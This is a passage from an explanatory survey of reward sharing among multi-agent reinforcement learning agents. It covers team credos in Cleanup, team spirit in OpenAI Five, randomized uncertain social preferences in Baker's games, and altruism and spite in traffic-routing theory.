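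|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.44 | 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Defect | Defect |

### Cooperating with outsiders

Radke and colleagues then had 25 agents in five teams play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a million episodes, with five random seeds. The agents were deep Q-networks, as in Gathering. Each agent saw its partner's team number but not which member it was facing or what that member had done before.

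In the main experiment, b was 5, c was 1 and partners were equally likely to come from any team. Selfish agents learned at once to defect on everyone, and agents that valued only the population's average learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents that valued only their team's average quickly learned to cooperate with teammates, but almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too. This is surprising, because helping an outsider lowers the team's total by 1 and reciprocity can't explain the behavior.

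Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less noisy and that success with teammates strongly encouraged the agents to cooperate. The agents may also have failed to notice that defecting on outsiders was better. In a team of five, when an agent loses 1 by cooperating, its reward falls by only 0.2, and its teammates' games change that reward at the same time. Each agent also used a single network for all partners, so a habit learned with teammates could have spread to outsiders. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

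The result held in some other settings but not all. Radke and colleagues tried three values of v (0.06, 0.2 and 0.5) and three costs (1, 2 and 3). According to their condition, purely team-focused agents had reason to cooperate in only one of the nine combinations, but they learned to cooperate in five.

At a cost of 1, slightly selfish agents (self weight 0.2) still cooperated more when the remaining weight was on their team than when it was on the population. The table suggests that spreading a weight of 0.8 over 25 agents puts too little on any one partner for agents to cooperate, while spreading it over five puts enough on each teammate.

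### Who cleans and who picks

For Cleanup, the researchers used six agents in three teams of two and trained them with PPO for 160 million steps. They tried 21 credos, changing the weights on self, team and population in steps of 0.2, and ran each with eight random seeds. Fully selfish agents did worst. Under five credos, agents earned at least 30% more than agents that fully shared rewards across the population. One of these credos put 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the population, and the other four put most of the weight on the team.

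The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In the best division that Radke and colleagues observed, two agents cleaned the river and four picked apples.

| Self, team, population | w on the teammate | w on each outsider | Typical division of labour | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 clean, 2 pick | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 clean, 4 pick | 305.5 |
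| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 cleans, 1 does some of both, 4 pick | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 clean, 4 pick | 299.4 |

With full sharing, too many agents cleaned, and the two pickers collected more than 700 apples each. A self weight of 0.2 was enough to make two of the cleaners move to the orchard. This credo puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the other agents, close to the 0.4 to 0.5 that Willis and colleagues found to work best with seven agents.

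The evidence for a division of labour comes from one run per credo, and Radke and colleagues chose each run to show the most common behaviour. In the run with a self weight of 0.2, four agents picked about 600 apples each. That would average about 400 over six agents, well above the 305.5 reported for the credo, so this run probably did much better than most.

When agents shared rewards only with a teammate, too much selfishness led to free-riding. At a self weight of 0.4, an agent received 0.7 for an apple it picked and 0.3 for one its teammate picked. Only one team settled into having one cleaner and one picker. In another team, the agent that might have cleaned full-time also picked apples and relied on the first team's cleaner. At a self weight of 0.2, an agent received 0.6 for its own apple and 0.4 for its teammate's, and two teams each supplied a cleaner.

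This still left one team free-riding on the other two. If four pickers collect 600 apples each, a team with one cleaner and one picker earns 600 in total, while a team with two pickers earns 1,200. Sharing within teams had solved the dilemma between teammates, but not the one between teams over who should supply the cleaners. Radke and colleagues still report high equality for these credos, because the cleaners received much of what their teammates picked.

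### A failure of incentives or of learning

Radke and colleagues say that cleaners under full sharing received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to learn to pick apples themselves. But under full sharing all six agents have the same reward, and the better division would raise it by about a third. They would all have gained from that division, so their failure to find it is a problem of learning.

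Radke and colleagues favour the explanation that credit for a shared reward is hard to assign, which Xu and colleagues also blamed in their groups of seven. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) explains why this gets harder as more agents share. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of picking an apple at any step. An agent that keeps its own payoff gets a reward only when it has just picked an apple. If six agents share, some reward arrives in 47% of steps, and if 25 share, in 93%. The agent's own apple is then worth only 1/6 or 1/25 as much to it.

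Multiplying the rewards by a constant wouldn't fix this, because it would amplify the noise as well. If agents pick independently, the value to an agent of its own apple is inversely proportional to the size of the group, but the noise in the shared reward is inversely proportional only to the square root of that size. In a group four times as large, the agent's effect on its own reward is half as large relative to the noise.

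Experiments with different team sizes support this. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, six agents played in either two teams of three or three teams of two, with rewards fully shared within each team. Both arrangements led to two cleaners and four pickers, the best division found. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke, Larson and colleagues likewise conclude that some team structures help agents specialise, while large teams perform poorly because agents can't tell whose actions mattered.

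The agents may also have got stuck in a worse division of labor. If only one cleaner moves to the orchard, the river may become dirtier before the other agents adjust, so the move looks like a mistake. A self weight makes that move more rewarding for the agent that tries it and makes the agent's own apples easier to detect in its reward. The experiments changed both at once, so they can't separate the two effects. One could train agents at a self weight of 0.2, then switch them to full sharing. If they kept the better division of labor, the difficulty would lie in finding it.

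A team's common reward can also depend on its best answer instead of an average. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language models on a reward that is positive if at least one member reaches the right answer, and slightly lower if the team generates a lot of text. It argues that an average would encourage each agent to solve the whole problem separately and then debate towards a consensus. Rewarding the best answer lets some agents do other useful work, although it doesn't identify which of them helped.

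### Agents that tune their own credo

If the best credo depends on the game, a designer won't usually know it in advance. Radke and Tilbury let agents find it during training. Each agent had one policy for moving, cleaning and picking, and a second, slower policy that could shift 0.2 of the agent's credo from one weight to another every 96 episodes. Both policies learned from the agent's own reward.

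Because agents could now have different credos, Radke and Tilbury changed how sharing worked. Each agent puts a fraction φ of its payoff into a team pot and a fraction ω into a population pot, and keeps the rest. The members of each pot then divide it in proportion to the fractions they put in. If one of two agents puts in all of its payoff and the other puts in half, the first draws two thirds of the pot and the second one third, regardless of how many apples either contributed.

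This rule favours cleaners. A cleaner has no apples to give up, so it loses nothing by committing its entire payoff to the population pot and can draw a large share. A picker does better by keeping more for itself. In the run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, one team's cleaner came to put more weight on the population and its picker more on itself.

All six agents began with full sharing across the population. Over four trials, they ended with an average reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents whose credo stayed fixed at full sharing. Agents that shared fully within teams of two did better than both groups. In the run examined in detail, one cleaner became a picker about halfway through training, after a period of putting more weight on its own reward and its team's. This change produced the division with two cleaners and four pickers.

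Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary. A fifth of the credo changes were random, and there was no comparison with agents whose credos changed only at random, so changing credos at all may have been enough to move the agents out of a poor division of work. Their fully sharing agents also settled on three cleaners and three pickers, instead of the four cleaners and two pickers in the earlier paper. Radke and Tilbury had switched to a newer version of the training software, which made agents learn more gradually. Full sharing did worse than team sharing in both papers, but the exact division it leads to seems to depend on details like this.

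### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The teams in Cleanup could benefit from each other's work. In Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy the other's base, only one team can win. OpenAI Five, a system that learned the game by playing against itself, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a parameter called team spirit, τ, which set how much of their rewards teammates shared:

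shared reward = (1 − τ) × own payoff + τ × team's average payoff

This is a credo with no weight on the population. A hero's payoff included points for gaining gold and experience and a 1-point penalty for dying. Destroying enemy buildings and winning the game gave points to every hero on the team, so even at τ = 0 the heroes had some common interests.

The program then subtracted the other team's average payoff from each hero's reward, so that the ten rewards added up to zero. If every hero gained the same amount of gold, no one's reward changed. OpenAI (2018) explained that this prevented the agents from finding situations in which both teams gained.

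Together, the two rules make a hero put positive weight on each teammate's payoff and negative weight on each enemy's. As team spirit rises, both weights grow in magnitude relative to the hero's weight on its own payoff.

| Team spirit (τ) | w on each teammate | w on each enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself so that its team kills two enemies. Leaving aside the gold and experience that kills bring, the hero loses 1 and the enemy team loses 2, an average of 0.4 per enemy hero. At τ = 0, the hero's reward changes by −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so it should refuse. At τ = 1, only the 0.2 fall in its team's average counts against it, so its reward changes by −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. More team spirit makes the hero more willing to give up its own payoff, both to help its teammates and to hurt the enemy.

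Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. They wanted agents to end up playing for the team, but found that low values made the learning signal less noisy at the start, when each hero still had to learn how to move and fight. In small-scale tests covering about a week of early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. The researchers expected 1 to work best later but did not test this.

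A second training run, called Rerun, weakens the case for full sharing. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch in the final version of the game and raised team spirit from 0.3 to only 0.8. They had planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five before they did. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which shows that a team can play at this level without ever sharing rewards fully. It doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, since OpenAI Five had also gone through ten months of changes to the game and its own network.

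In both Dota 2 and Cleanup, researchers found that sharing too much reward made it harder for agents to learn from their own actions. OpenAI therefore started with little sharing and increased it during training. Radke and colleagues kept each credo fixed throughout training, so their agents might also have found the better division of labor under full sharing if they had started out more selfish.

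### Cooperation used for attack

The heroes could not send each other messages, but they learned to act together. OpenAI described an early version that ambushed enemy heroes, gathered to destroy towers before the other side could respond, and gave up its own safer part of the map to contest the enemy's. A professional commentator said it felt like playing against "five selfless players". Later versions concentrated gold on their strongest heroes and relied heavily on large group battles.

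These agents cooperated with teammates and attacked the other team because both raised their reward. At τ = 1, each team's combined objective is its own total payoff minus the enemy's, so the two teams' objectives are exact opposites. Sharing rewards within a team removes conflicts between its members and makes the team a more effective opponent.

The team-focused agents in Cleanup shared just as much with each other but gave outsiders zero weight. They took advantage of other teams' cleaning. In the 2022 experiments, they rarely used the beam that fines other agents, and using it earns the shooter no apples. How much teammates share is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat another group. That depends on whether their group can gain from the other group's losses and on how much weight they give outsiders.

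In Dota 2, both encouraged attack. The negative weight probably wasn't necessary for fighting, because a team indifferent to its enemies' rewards still has to destroy their base to win. But it did remove any benefit from both teams gathering gold peacefully. Berner and colleagues don't report a run without it, so its separate effect is unknown.

Designers of other team games have found this part of the reward hard to set. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) gives all teammates the same reward and penalises them whenever the other team scores. The penalty's size had a "huge effect" on how the agents played. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, teammates share a reward that is higher the healthier their own side is and lower the healthier the enemy is. They also lose 1 for a defeat, which often led them to avoid combat altogether. The designers then counted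 a tie at the time limit as a loss for the learning team, so that it couldn't succeed just by staying out of reach.

The skills OpenAI Five learned for fighting carried over to new partners. After the 2019 finals, OpenAI reported that the agents had a rudimentary ability to play alongside humans, even though they had trained only to beat other bots.

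## Agents unsure who shares their rewards

Baker trained agents that had to work out during play who their teammates were, unlike the heroes in Dota 2, who always knew. The groups changed in every episode, and each agent had only unreliable information about them. Baker called the method randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP). When the trained agents later played with no reward sharing, they often still cooperated, and they punished partners that didn't.

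Baker wanted agents that could cope with uncooperative partners. An agent that has only met cooperators has no experience of defection, so nobody can predict how it will respond to a defector. Selfish agents trained together soon all defect, and after that they never meet a cooperator.

### New weights in every episode

At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into groups at random, which may leave some alone. It gives each agent random weights between 0 and 1 for its own payoff and its teammates' payoffs, then rescales each agent's weights to add up to 1. For example, an agent that draws 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its only teammate has w = 0.5. The reverse draw is equally likely and would make the agent value its teammate's payoff twice as much as its own. Payoffs of agents outside the group have zero weight.

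These weights fill in the reward matrix. Each agent sees the whole matrix, but with random noise added to every entry. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent and each relationship, up to a fixed maximum, and gives each agent the noise levels for its own readings. One agent may know almost exactly who shares rewards with whom while another has little idea, and neither can see how well informed the other is.

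Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents could remember what a partner had done earlier in the episode. In most of the experiments, each agent in a training game had a 10% chance of being replaced by an older version of itself, which exposed the others to more varied behaviour.

For the tests, Baker switched off the noise as well as the sharing, so the agents saw correctly that nobody shared rewards with anyone.

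### Why doubt makes behaviour informative

Baker compares agents unsure who shares their rewards to a team that earns a reward for completing a randomly chosen task. If only one member knows the task, the others have to follow that member's lead. Similarly, an agent that can't tell friend from foe may learn to follow a partner that can.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce reciprocity. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so an agent that puts a weight above one half on its partner's reward gains by cooperating even in a single round.

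Suppose one agent doesn't know whether it shares a group with its partner, but the partner does. When there are only two agents, they share a group in half of all episodes. In those episodes, the agent's weights on the two payoffs average one half each, so cooperating changes its reward by −1 + 2 = 1 on average. In the other half, cooperating lowers its reward by 2, so without further information the agent should defect.

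Now suppose the partner considers only its immediate reward. It always defects outside a shared group, but within one it cooperates if its weight is above one half, which happens three times out of four. The partner's action then changes what the agent should do.

| What the partner did | Chance that they share a group | Average change in the agent's reward from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | −0.5 |
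| Cooperated | 100% | 1 |
| Defected | 20% | −1.4 |

The agent does best to copy its partner, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. If both agents already knew who was in which group, the agent would learn nothing new about its own reward from its partner's action and would not have this reason to copy it.

### Cooperation and punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Baker trained pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and tested them over exactly ten rounds. Selfish agents learned to defect in every round. Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when the maximum noise was higher.

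The agents defected more often against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were not simply cooperating with everyone. Some noise in training was important for keeping this reciprocity stable.

Baker also moved the random weights gradually towards equal sharing within each group. With almost equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged. This fits the explanation above, since agents that know they share everything equally have reason to cooperate whatever their partner does, while agents that know they share nothing gain by defecting in each round. An agent counted as reciprocating if it defected just once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. This low bar makes the lack of reciprocity under almost equal sharing more striking, but it also means that some agents that passed may have responded only weakly to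 their partner.

Doubt alone was not enough. What mattered was that the agents had different information.

| Noise during training | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|
| Different noise levels, different readings | Agents cooperate and punish defectors |
| Same noise levels, different readings | Agents cooperate, often even with a constant defector |
| Same noise levels, same readings | Agents always defect |

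With identical readings, both agents are just as unsure about their relationship, but neither has anything to learn about it from the other.

### Cooperating when the last round is known

The agents' continued cooperation in the tests is harder to explain, because each could see that it had no stake in its partner's payoff. A NeurIPS referee who read Baker's draft asked about this and suggested that the agents cooperated because they couldn't see how much their partners knew. A partner might still think they were on the same team and be willing to cooperate.

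Economists had already shown that this kind of doubt can sustain cooperation between selfish, rational players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, such players should defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved that a small doubt about one player can stop this reasoning.

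In the main model, one player thinks there is a small probability q that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A selfish player can exploit that doubt by playing tit-for-tat. If it ever departs from the strategy, its opponent learns that it is selfish, and both defect from then on.

Halving Baker's payoffs puts them on the scale that Kreps and colleagues use, with 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Giving itself away earns the selfish player at most 2 now and nothing later. Keeping up the act may cost it 1 now, but preserves the chance of cooperation in all the remaining rounds. With T for the temptation payoff and S for the sucker's payoff, the act is certainly worth keeping up while the number of remaining rounds is greater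 than:

(2T − 4S + 2q) / q

If q is 10%, this comes to 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the selfish player would imitate tit-for-tat for more than 900, and its opponent has good reason to cooperate for most of that time. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. They point out that their limits are loose. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

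Their second model is closer to RUSP, because the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, as in a Stag Hunt. The players can then cooperate until the last few rounds, taking any earlier defection as proof of selfishness. This result is weaker because both players must have the doubt, and there are still equilibria without lasting cooperation, so each player must also expect the other to cooperate.

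A player can also be unsure what its opponent knows. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which a player is selfish and its opponent knows this, but the player isn't sure that the opponent knows. The player still imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive the opponent, and the opponent cooperates because it gains too. In a similar test by Baker, each agent sees that nobody shares rewards but doesn't know whether its partner sees this too. He also mentions that agents generally did better in tests when told their readings were unreliable, even though the readings were accurate.

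The theorem explains only part of Baker's result, however. His training games had no known last round, so selfish agents could have cooperated in equilibrium even if they were certain about each other's rewards. With a 90% chance of another round, two cooperators can expect 20 each from the current round onwards, whereas an agent that exploits an unforgiving partner gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. The selfish learners did not reach this equilibrium, but training with random weights and noise helped agents find it.

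Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in an experiment, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and concluded that people seem to behave much as it predicts. The model assumes the initial doubt, but Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* shows how that doubt could arise by itself when rational players are added to an evolutionary model.

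### Doubt without shared rewards

Uncertainty about strategies can have a similar effect even if agents never share rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the time an agent played another learner, and the other half it played a simple program whose probabilities of cooperating after each combination of moves were set at random. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or trained agents only against another learner, both agents ended up defecting.

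Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual pressure. Agents that face many unknown opponents learn to adapt to each one during a game. A second agent can exploit this by rewarding and punishing the adaptive agent until it cooperates on unfair terms. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Neither agent's objective has to give any weight to the other's payoff, in training or afterwards.

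Uncertainty can also reduce cooperation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), pairs of agents played public-goods games with a multiplier that changed from game to game. Investing in the common pot wastes money when the multiplier is below 1, and benefits the investor whatever the other agent does when it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the agents face a social dilemma. When agents' observations of the multiplier were noisy, they invested less, even in games where investing was in their own interest.

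The agents in these experiments met only occasionally, so they had no shared history to help them correct a misjudgment of a partner. This probably explains the difference from Baker's result. Cooperation improved when agents could see each other's reputations, which they earned by cooperating with reputable partners and defecting against disreputable ones. It also improved when agents got an extra reward for choosing actions that would do well against a copy of themselves.

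### Judging an agent by its past games

Baker also tested whether agents would form reputations without such a rule. In a three-agent version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the program picked two agents at random to play each round while the third watched. Each agent had a code that identified it to the others.

In one test, Baker replaced one agent with a program that either always defected or always cooperated. The agent under test watched until the last round, then played this program for the first time. More often than not, it defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. Selfish agents and agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

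In this test, the watching agent could have reacted to how much defection it had seen overall, without remembering who did what, because a constant defector would also provoke the third agent into defecting. A harder test put a trained agent and a constant defector in the same game. The agent being tested first played a few rounds with the trained agent, then watched those two play each other, and finally played both. It should have cooperated only with its trained partner. It cooperated more with that partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some training runs, but was far from reliable. It also needed noise and a large share of games against older versions of the policy during training.

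Even success in the harder test has another possible explanation. The agent had already played with the cooperative partner but not with the defector, so it could have chosen whether to cooperate based on familiarity alone. A referee of Baker's draft similarly questioned whether the reputation experiments separated an agent's own experience of a partner from what it had learned by watching.

Reputation is hard to learn because the benefits of a good action arrive late and through other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents donate and recipients rate the donors. A donation can affect the donor's rating, which affects how later partners treat the donor. Standard learning methods treated everyone the same whenever the best policy was to treat partners differently according to their reputation. Lin and colleagues instead had the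 agent model how others rate and respond, and used these models to calculate the effect of each action. The agent reached 99% of the payoff it would get under full cooperation. However, it was joining a population with settled rules, whereas Baker's agents had to develop theirs together.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) limits its method to two players so that it is always clear whom to punish. The agent never sees its partner's payoffs, so it estimates them as what it would expect to earn in the partner's position. It then adds this estimate to its own expected payoff, with a positive weight when cooperating and a negative weight when punishing. By switching between cooperation and punishment, one such agent could get ordinary selfish learners to cooperate. The estimate is useful only if the game is similar for both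 players.

### Finding a partner in Prisoner's Buddy

In the three-agent game, the program assigned which agents played each other. Baker designed Prisoner's Buddy to see whether agents could form lasting pairs on their own. In each round, an agent chooses another agent or sits out.

- Two agents that choose each other get 2 each.
- An agent whose choice is not returned gets −2, and the agent it chose gets 1.
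- An agent that chooses nobody gets 0 for that choice.

With two agents, this game is a Stag Hunt, but with more, an agent can gain by betraying its partner. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair, and Alice switches to Eve, who chooses her back. Alice gets 2 from the new pair and 1 because Bob still chose her, for a total of 3 instead of the 2 she would have got by staying. Bob drops from 2 to −2.

Baker used five agents and an average of ten rounds per episode. Between rounds, the agents had four steps to signal a choice without gaining or losing anything. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with RUSP split into pairs, and most pairs that formed at the start lasted nearly the whole episode. Two changes to training made this more reliable: adding more noise, and dividing agents into separate groups instead of giving each agent some weight on every other agent's reward.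 Baker had expected the grouping to help, since practice in small groups might teach agents to form them.

One of the five agents is always left without a partner. It can sit out and get 0, so the pairs do well without having to attack it.

### Two against one in Oasis

The agent left out fared much worse in Oasis, a game in a simulated physical world where three agents compete for one source of food. Each agent starts with 20 health, the maximum, and loses 1 per step. The food provides between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, divided equally among the agents eating it. Two agents eating together get at least 1.05 each, enough to survive indefinitely, but three get at most 0.9 each and slowly starve.

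Instead of eating, an agent can attack another agent that is close and in front of it. Each attack takes away 5 health. A lone attacker needs four hits to kill an agent that has full health and isn't eating, but two attackers can do it in two steps. Agents get a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive. An agent that dies loses 100 in reward and spends the next 100 steps at the edge of the area, earning nothing, before it can return.

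Two agents therefore gain by driving out the third, but the agents first have to settle which two will team up. They may also be tempted to change sides. Suppose Alice and Bob kill Eve, and Bob is injured in the fight. When Eve returns with full health, Alice might do better in the short term by joining her against Bob. Baker argues that this makes Oasis a social dilemma, since an agent benefits in the long run from always having a partner. One referee had found no real argument for this in Baker's draft.

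Selfish agents failed to form coalitions, and their deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with RUSP died less often and earned more on average. As training went on, a growing share of their deaths fell on a single agent in each episode. With the maximum noise set at 1, one agent could account for up to 90% of deaths. Two agents had learned to share the food and keep the third away from it.

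This equilibrium was both cooperative and aggressive, because the two partners refrained from attacking each other in order to exclude a third agent, which kept dying. No agent ever had a negative weight on another's payoff, and in the tests no agent had any weight on another's payoff. Agents gained from attacking because it secured food. During training, they had reason to protect their teammates but not to spare outsiders, much like the teams in Cleanup that took advantage of other teams' cleaners.

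The higher average payoff doesn't show that excluding one agent was best for the three as a group. There is too little food to prevent all deaths, but the same agent doesn't have to die every time. Under the game's rules, three agents with full health could eat together for 67 to 200 steps before starving. If one then went without food, the other two could survive, and a different agent could go without later. This would spread the deaths and probably reduce their number, since a coalition that attacks the third agent on sight can kill it roughly every 100 steps. None of the agents learned to ration food this way.

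The evidence that coalitions formed is also stronger than the evidence that they helped. According to the meta-review of Baker's draft, average rewards and total deaths looked the same under every training method, although the published paper reports an improvement in both. In a separate run with fixed teams, two agents controlled the food more consistently and got higher rewards than agents trained with RUSP. Baker concludes that the coalitions were imperfect because of a failure to learn, not because of the game itself.

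Even among allies, the number of attacks can be a misleading measure of aggression. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* describes agents that fired often to stop others from depleting their favoured group's resources, and classifies this as cooperation. Agents outside the alliance fired even more consistently, but for their own gain. These outsiders were more aggressive than the alliance, whereas in Oasis the coalition used force to keep its victim out.

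### Costs and open questions

Baker tested only small groups, and learning was slow. In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. He expects larger groups to make it much harder to work out whose actions earned a reward, and suggests gradually increasing how much agents share rewards, as in OpenAI Five.

It is also unclear how widely the method works. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments used a single set of payoffs. In Cleanup and Harvest, random weights led to cooperation, but noise made no difference, so doubt about who shares rewards isn't always needed. The main comparison was with selfish agents, and a referee of Baker's draft also wanted comparisons with methods such as inequity aversion. According to the meta-review, two referees thought the paper ground-breaking, while the other two did not think it was ready to publish. The meta-reviewer thought the conference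 could accept the paper but asked for a theoretical basis. The published version cites Kreps and colleagues but has no proof of its own.

After the first version of the paper, Baker also tried negative weights and found that reputations emerged "much more stably", though he gives no figures. Negative weights would make some partners spiteful, so remembering who had done what would matter more, but they would also give agents practice in harming others at their own expense. Baker doesn't report whether agents trained this way were more aggressive once the negative weights were removed.

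## Altruism and spite in traffic and auctions

Baker's agents had weights that changed in every episode, and finding out what those weights did required long training. In simpler games, the effect of a weight on the equilibria can be worked out with algebra. Traffic and auctions are the best-studied cases, and they include negative weights. Willis and colleagues point out that such results are limited to games simple enough to analyse mathematically. For those games, however, a proof applies to every road network of a given kind rather than to a handful of training runs.

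### Two roads

*Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (Chen and Kempe, 2008) studies drivers who choose routes through a road network and who each have a negligible effect on traffic. Each driver minimises their own travel time plus w times the delay they cause everyone else.

The simplest example has two roads between the same two towns. The first takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, and the second always takes one hour. Selfish drivers all take the first road because it never takes longer than the second, so everyone's trip takes one hour.

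A driver on the first road also slows down the others. Suppose 600 of 1,000 drivers are on that road, so each has a travel time of 0.6. One more driver adds 0.001 to the travel time of each of the 600, or 0.6 in total. The total delay a driver causes equals its own travel time, so a driver with weight w treats the first road as if it took x + wx. The two roads seem equally good when (1 + w)x = 1, so a share of 1/(1 + w) of the drivers takes the first road.

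| Weight w | Share on the first road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 7/9 (0.78) |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 (0.75) |

The lowest possible average travel time is 3/4, so a weight of w = 0.5 already achieves eight ninths of the possible reduction. At this weight, only drivers on the first road benefit. Their travel time is 0.67, while drivers on the second road still take 1, as they would if everyone were selfish.

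Chen and Kempe proved limits on the price of anarchy, measured here in total delay. If delays rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2w − w²). This limit is 1.33 for selfish drivers (w = 0), 1.07 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. The two-road network reaches the limit at w = 0.5 if the second road has a delay of 1.5. Everyone then stays on the first road and has a delay of 1, although the lowest possible average delay is about 0.94.

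Selfish driving increases delay much more when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the delay is x to the tenth power on the first road and 1 on the second, selfish drivers still all face a delay of 1, but the best average is 0.28. The ratio of selfish delay to the minimum grows without limit as the power rises. But Chen and Kempe showed that with a weight of at least w, the ratio can't exceed 1/w for any network and almost any delay function, so at w = 0.5 total delay is at most twice the minimum.

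Their straight-line formula also covers spite, and at w = −0.5 the limit rises to 2.29. Suppose the travel time on the second road is 0.5. Selfish drivers split evenly between the roads, and each has a travel time of 0.5. Drivers with a weight of −0.5 all take the first road and have a travel time of 1, because they count half of the delay they cause others as a benefit. Each could halve their own travel time by switching to the empty road.

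Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) note in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that charging drivers a toll equal to the delay they cause makes them behave as if they cared about one another, even if they don't. A driver that minds a unit of toll half as much as a unit of delay chooses its route like an agent with w = 0.5.

### Mixing altruists with selfish drivers

A developer of self-driving cars could give its fleet a positive weight, but the other drivers would remain selfish. In the original two-road example, if half of the drivers have w = 1 and half have w = 0, the altruists take the second road and the selfish drivers take the first. The altruists' travel time is 1 and the selfish drivers' is 0.5, so the average is 0.75, the lowest possible. Chen and Kempe showed that, for any set of parallel roads between two points, the limit of 1/w still holds when w is the average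 weight in the population.

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows, however, that adding altruists can increase total delay above the all-selfish level in networks that join roads end to end as well as side by side. The worst possible increase is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, shrinks to nothing as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%, and grows with the steepness of the delay functions. For any substantial mix, the worst-case ratio of mixed to all-selfish delay is larger than the price of anarchy for all-selfish traffic.

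These are worst cases, and a particular city may be far from them. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) also warns that partial adoption of altruism can worsen congestion, and it seeks conditions under which a fleet operator can rely on altruism to reduce it.

### When one driver makes a difference

The results change again if there are only a few drivers, each large enough to slow the others noticeably. In *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010) found that the worst equilibrium in this case can get worse as altruism rises.

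For example, suppose two drivers, A and B, each have a home road. Using a road costs each driver 1 for every driver on it, plus 1.5 if it is the other driver's home road. Both do best when each uses their own home road, but suppose they start on each other's.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both on their own roads | 1 | 1 |
| Both on each other's roads | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A goes home, B stays where it is | 2 | 3.5 |

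If A is selfish, it goes home and lowers its own cost by 0.5. B then goes home too, and each has a cost of 1. But A's move raises B's cost by 1, so if the weight w that A puts on B's cost is above 0.5, A stays where it is. B reasons in the same way, and both remain at a cost of 2.5 out of consideration for each other. Even at w = 1, when the two have the same objective, they would have to move together to lower the total cost, because A's return alone raises it from 5 to 5.5.

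Many small drivers would not get stuck like this. If A were a stream of tiny cars, the first one to go home would delay the cars already there by as much as it relieved the cars it left behind. It would save 1.5 in access costs and do no net harm, so it would go home at any weight from 0 to 1.

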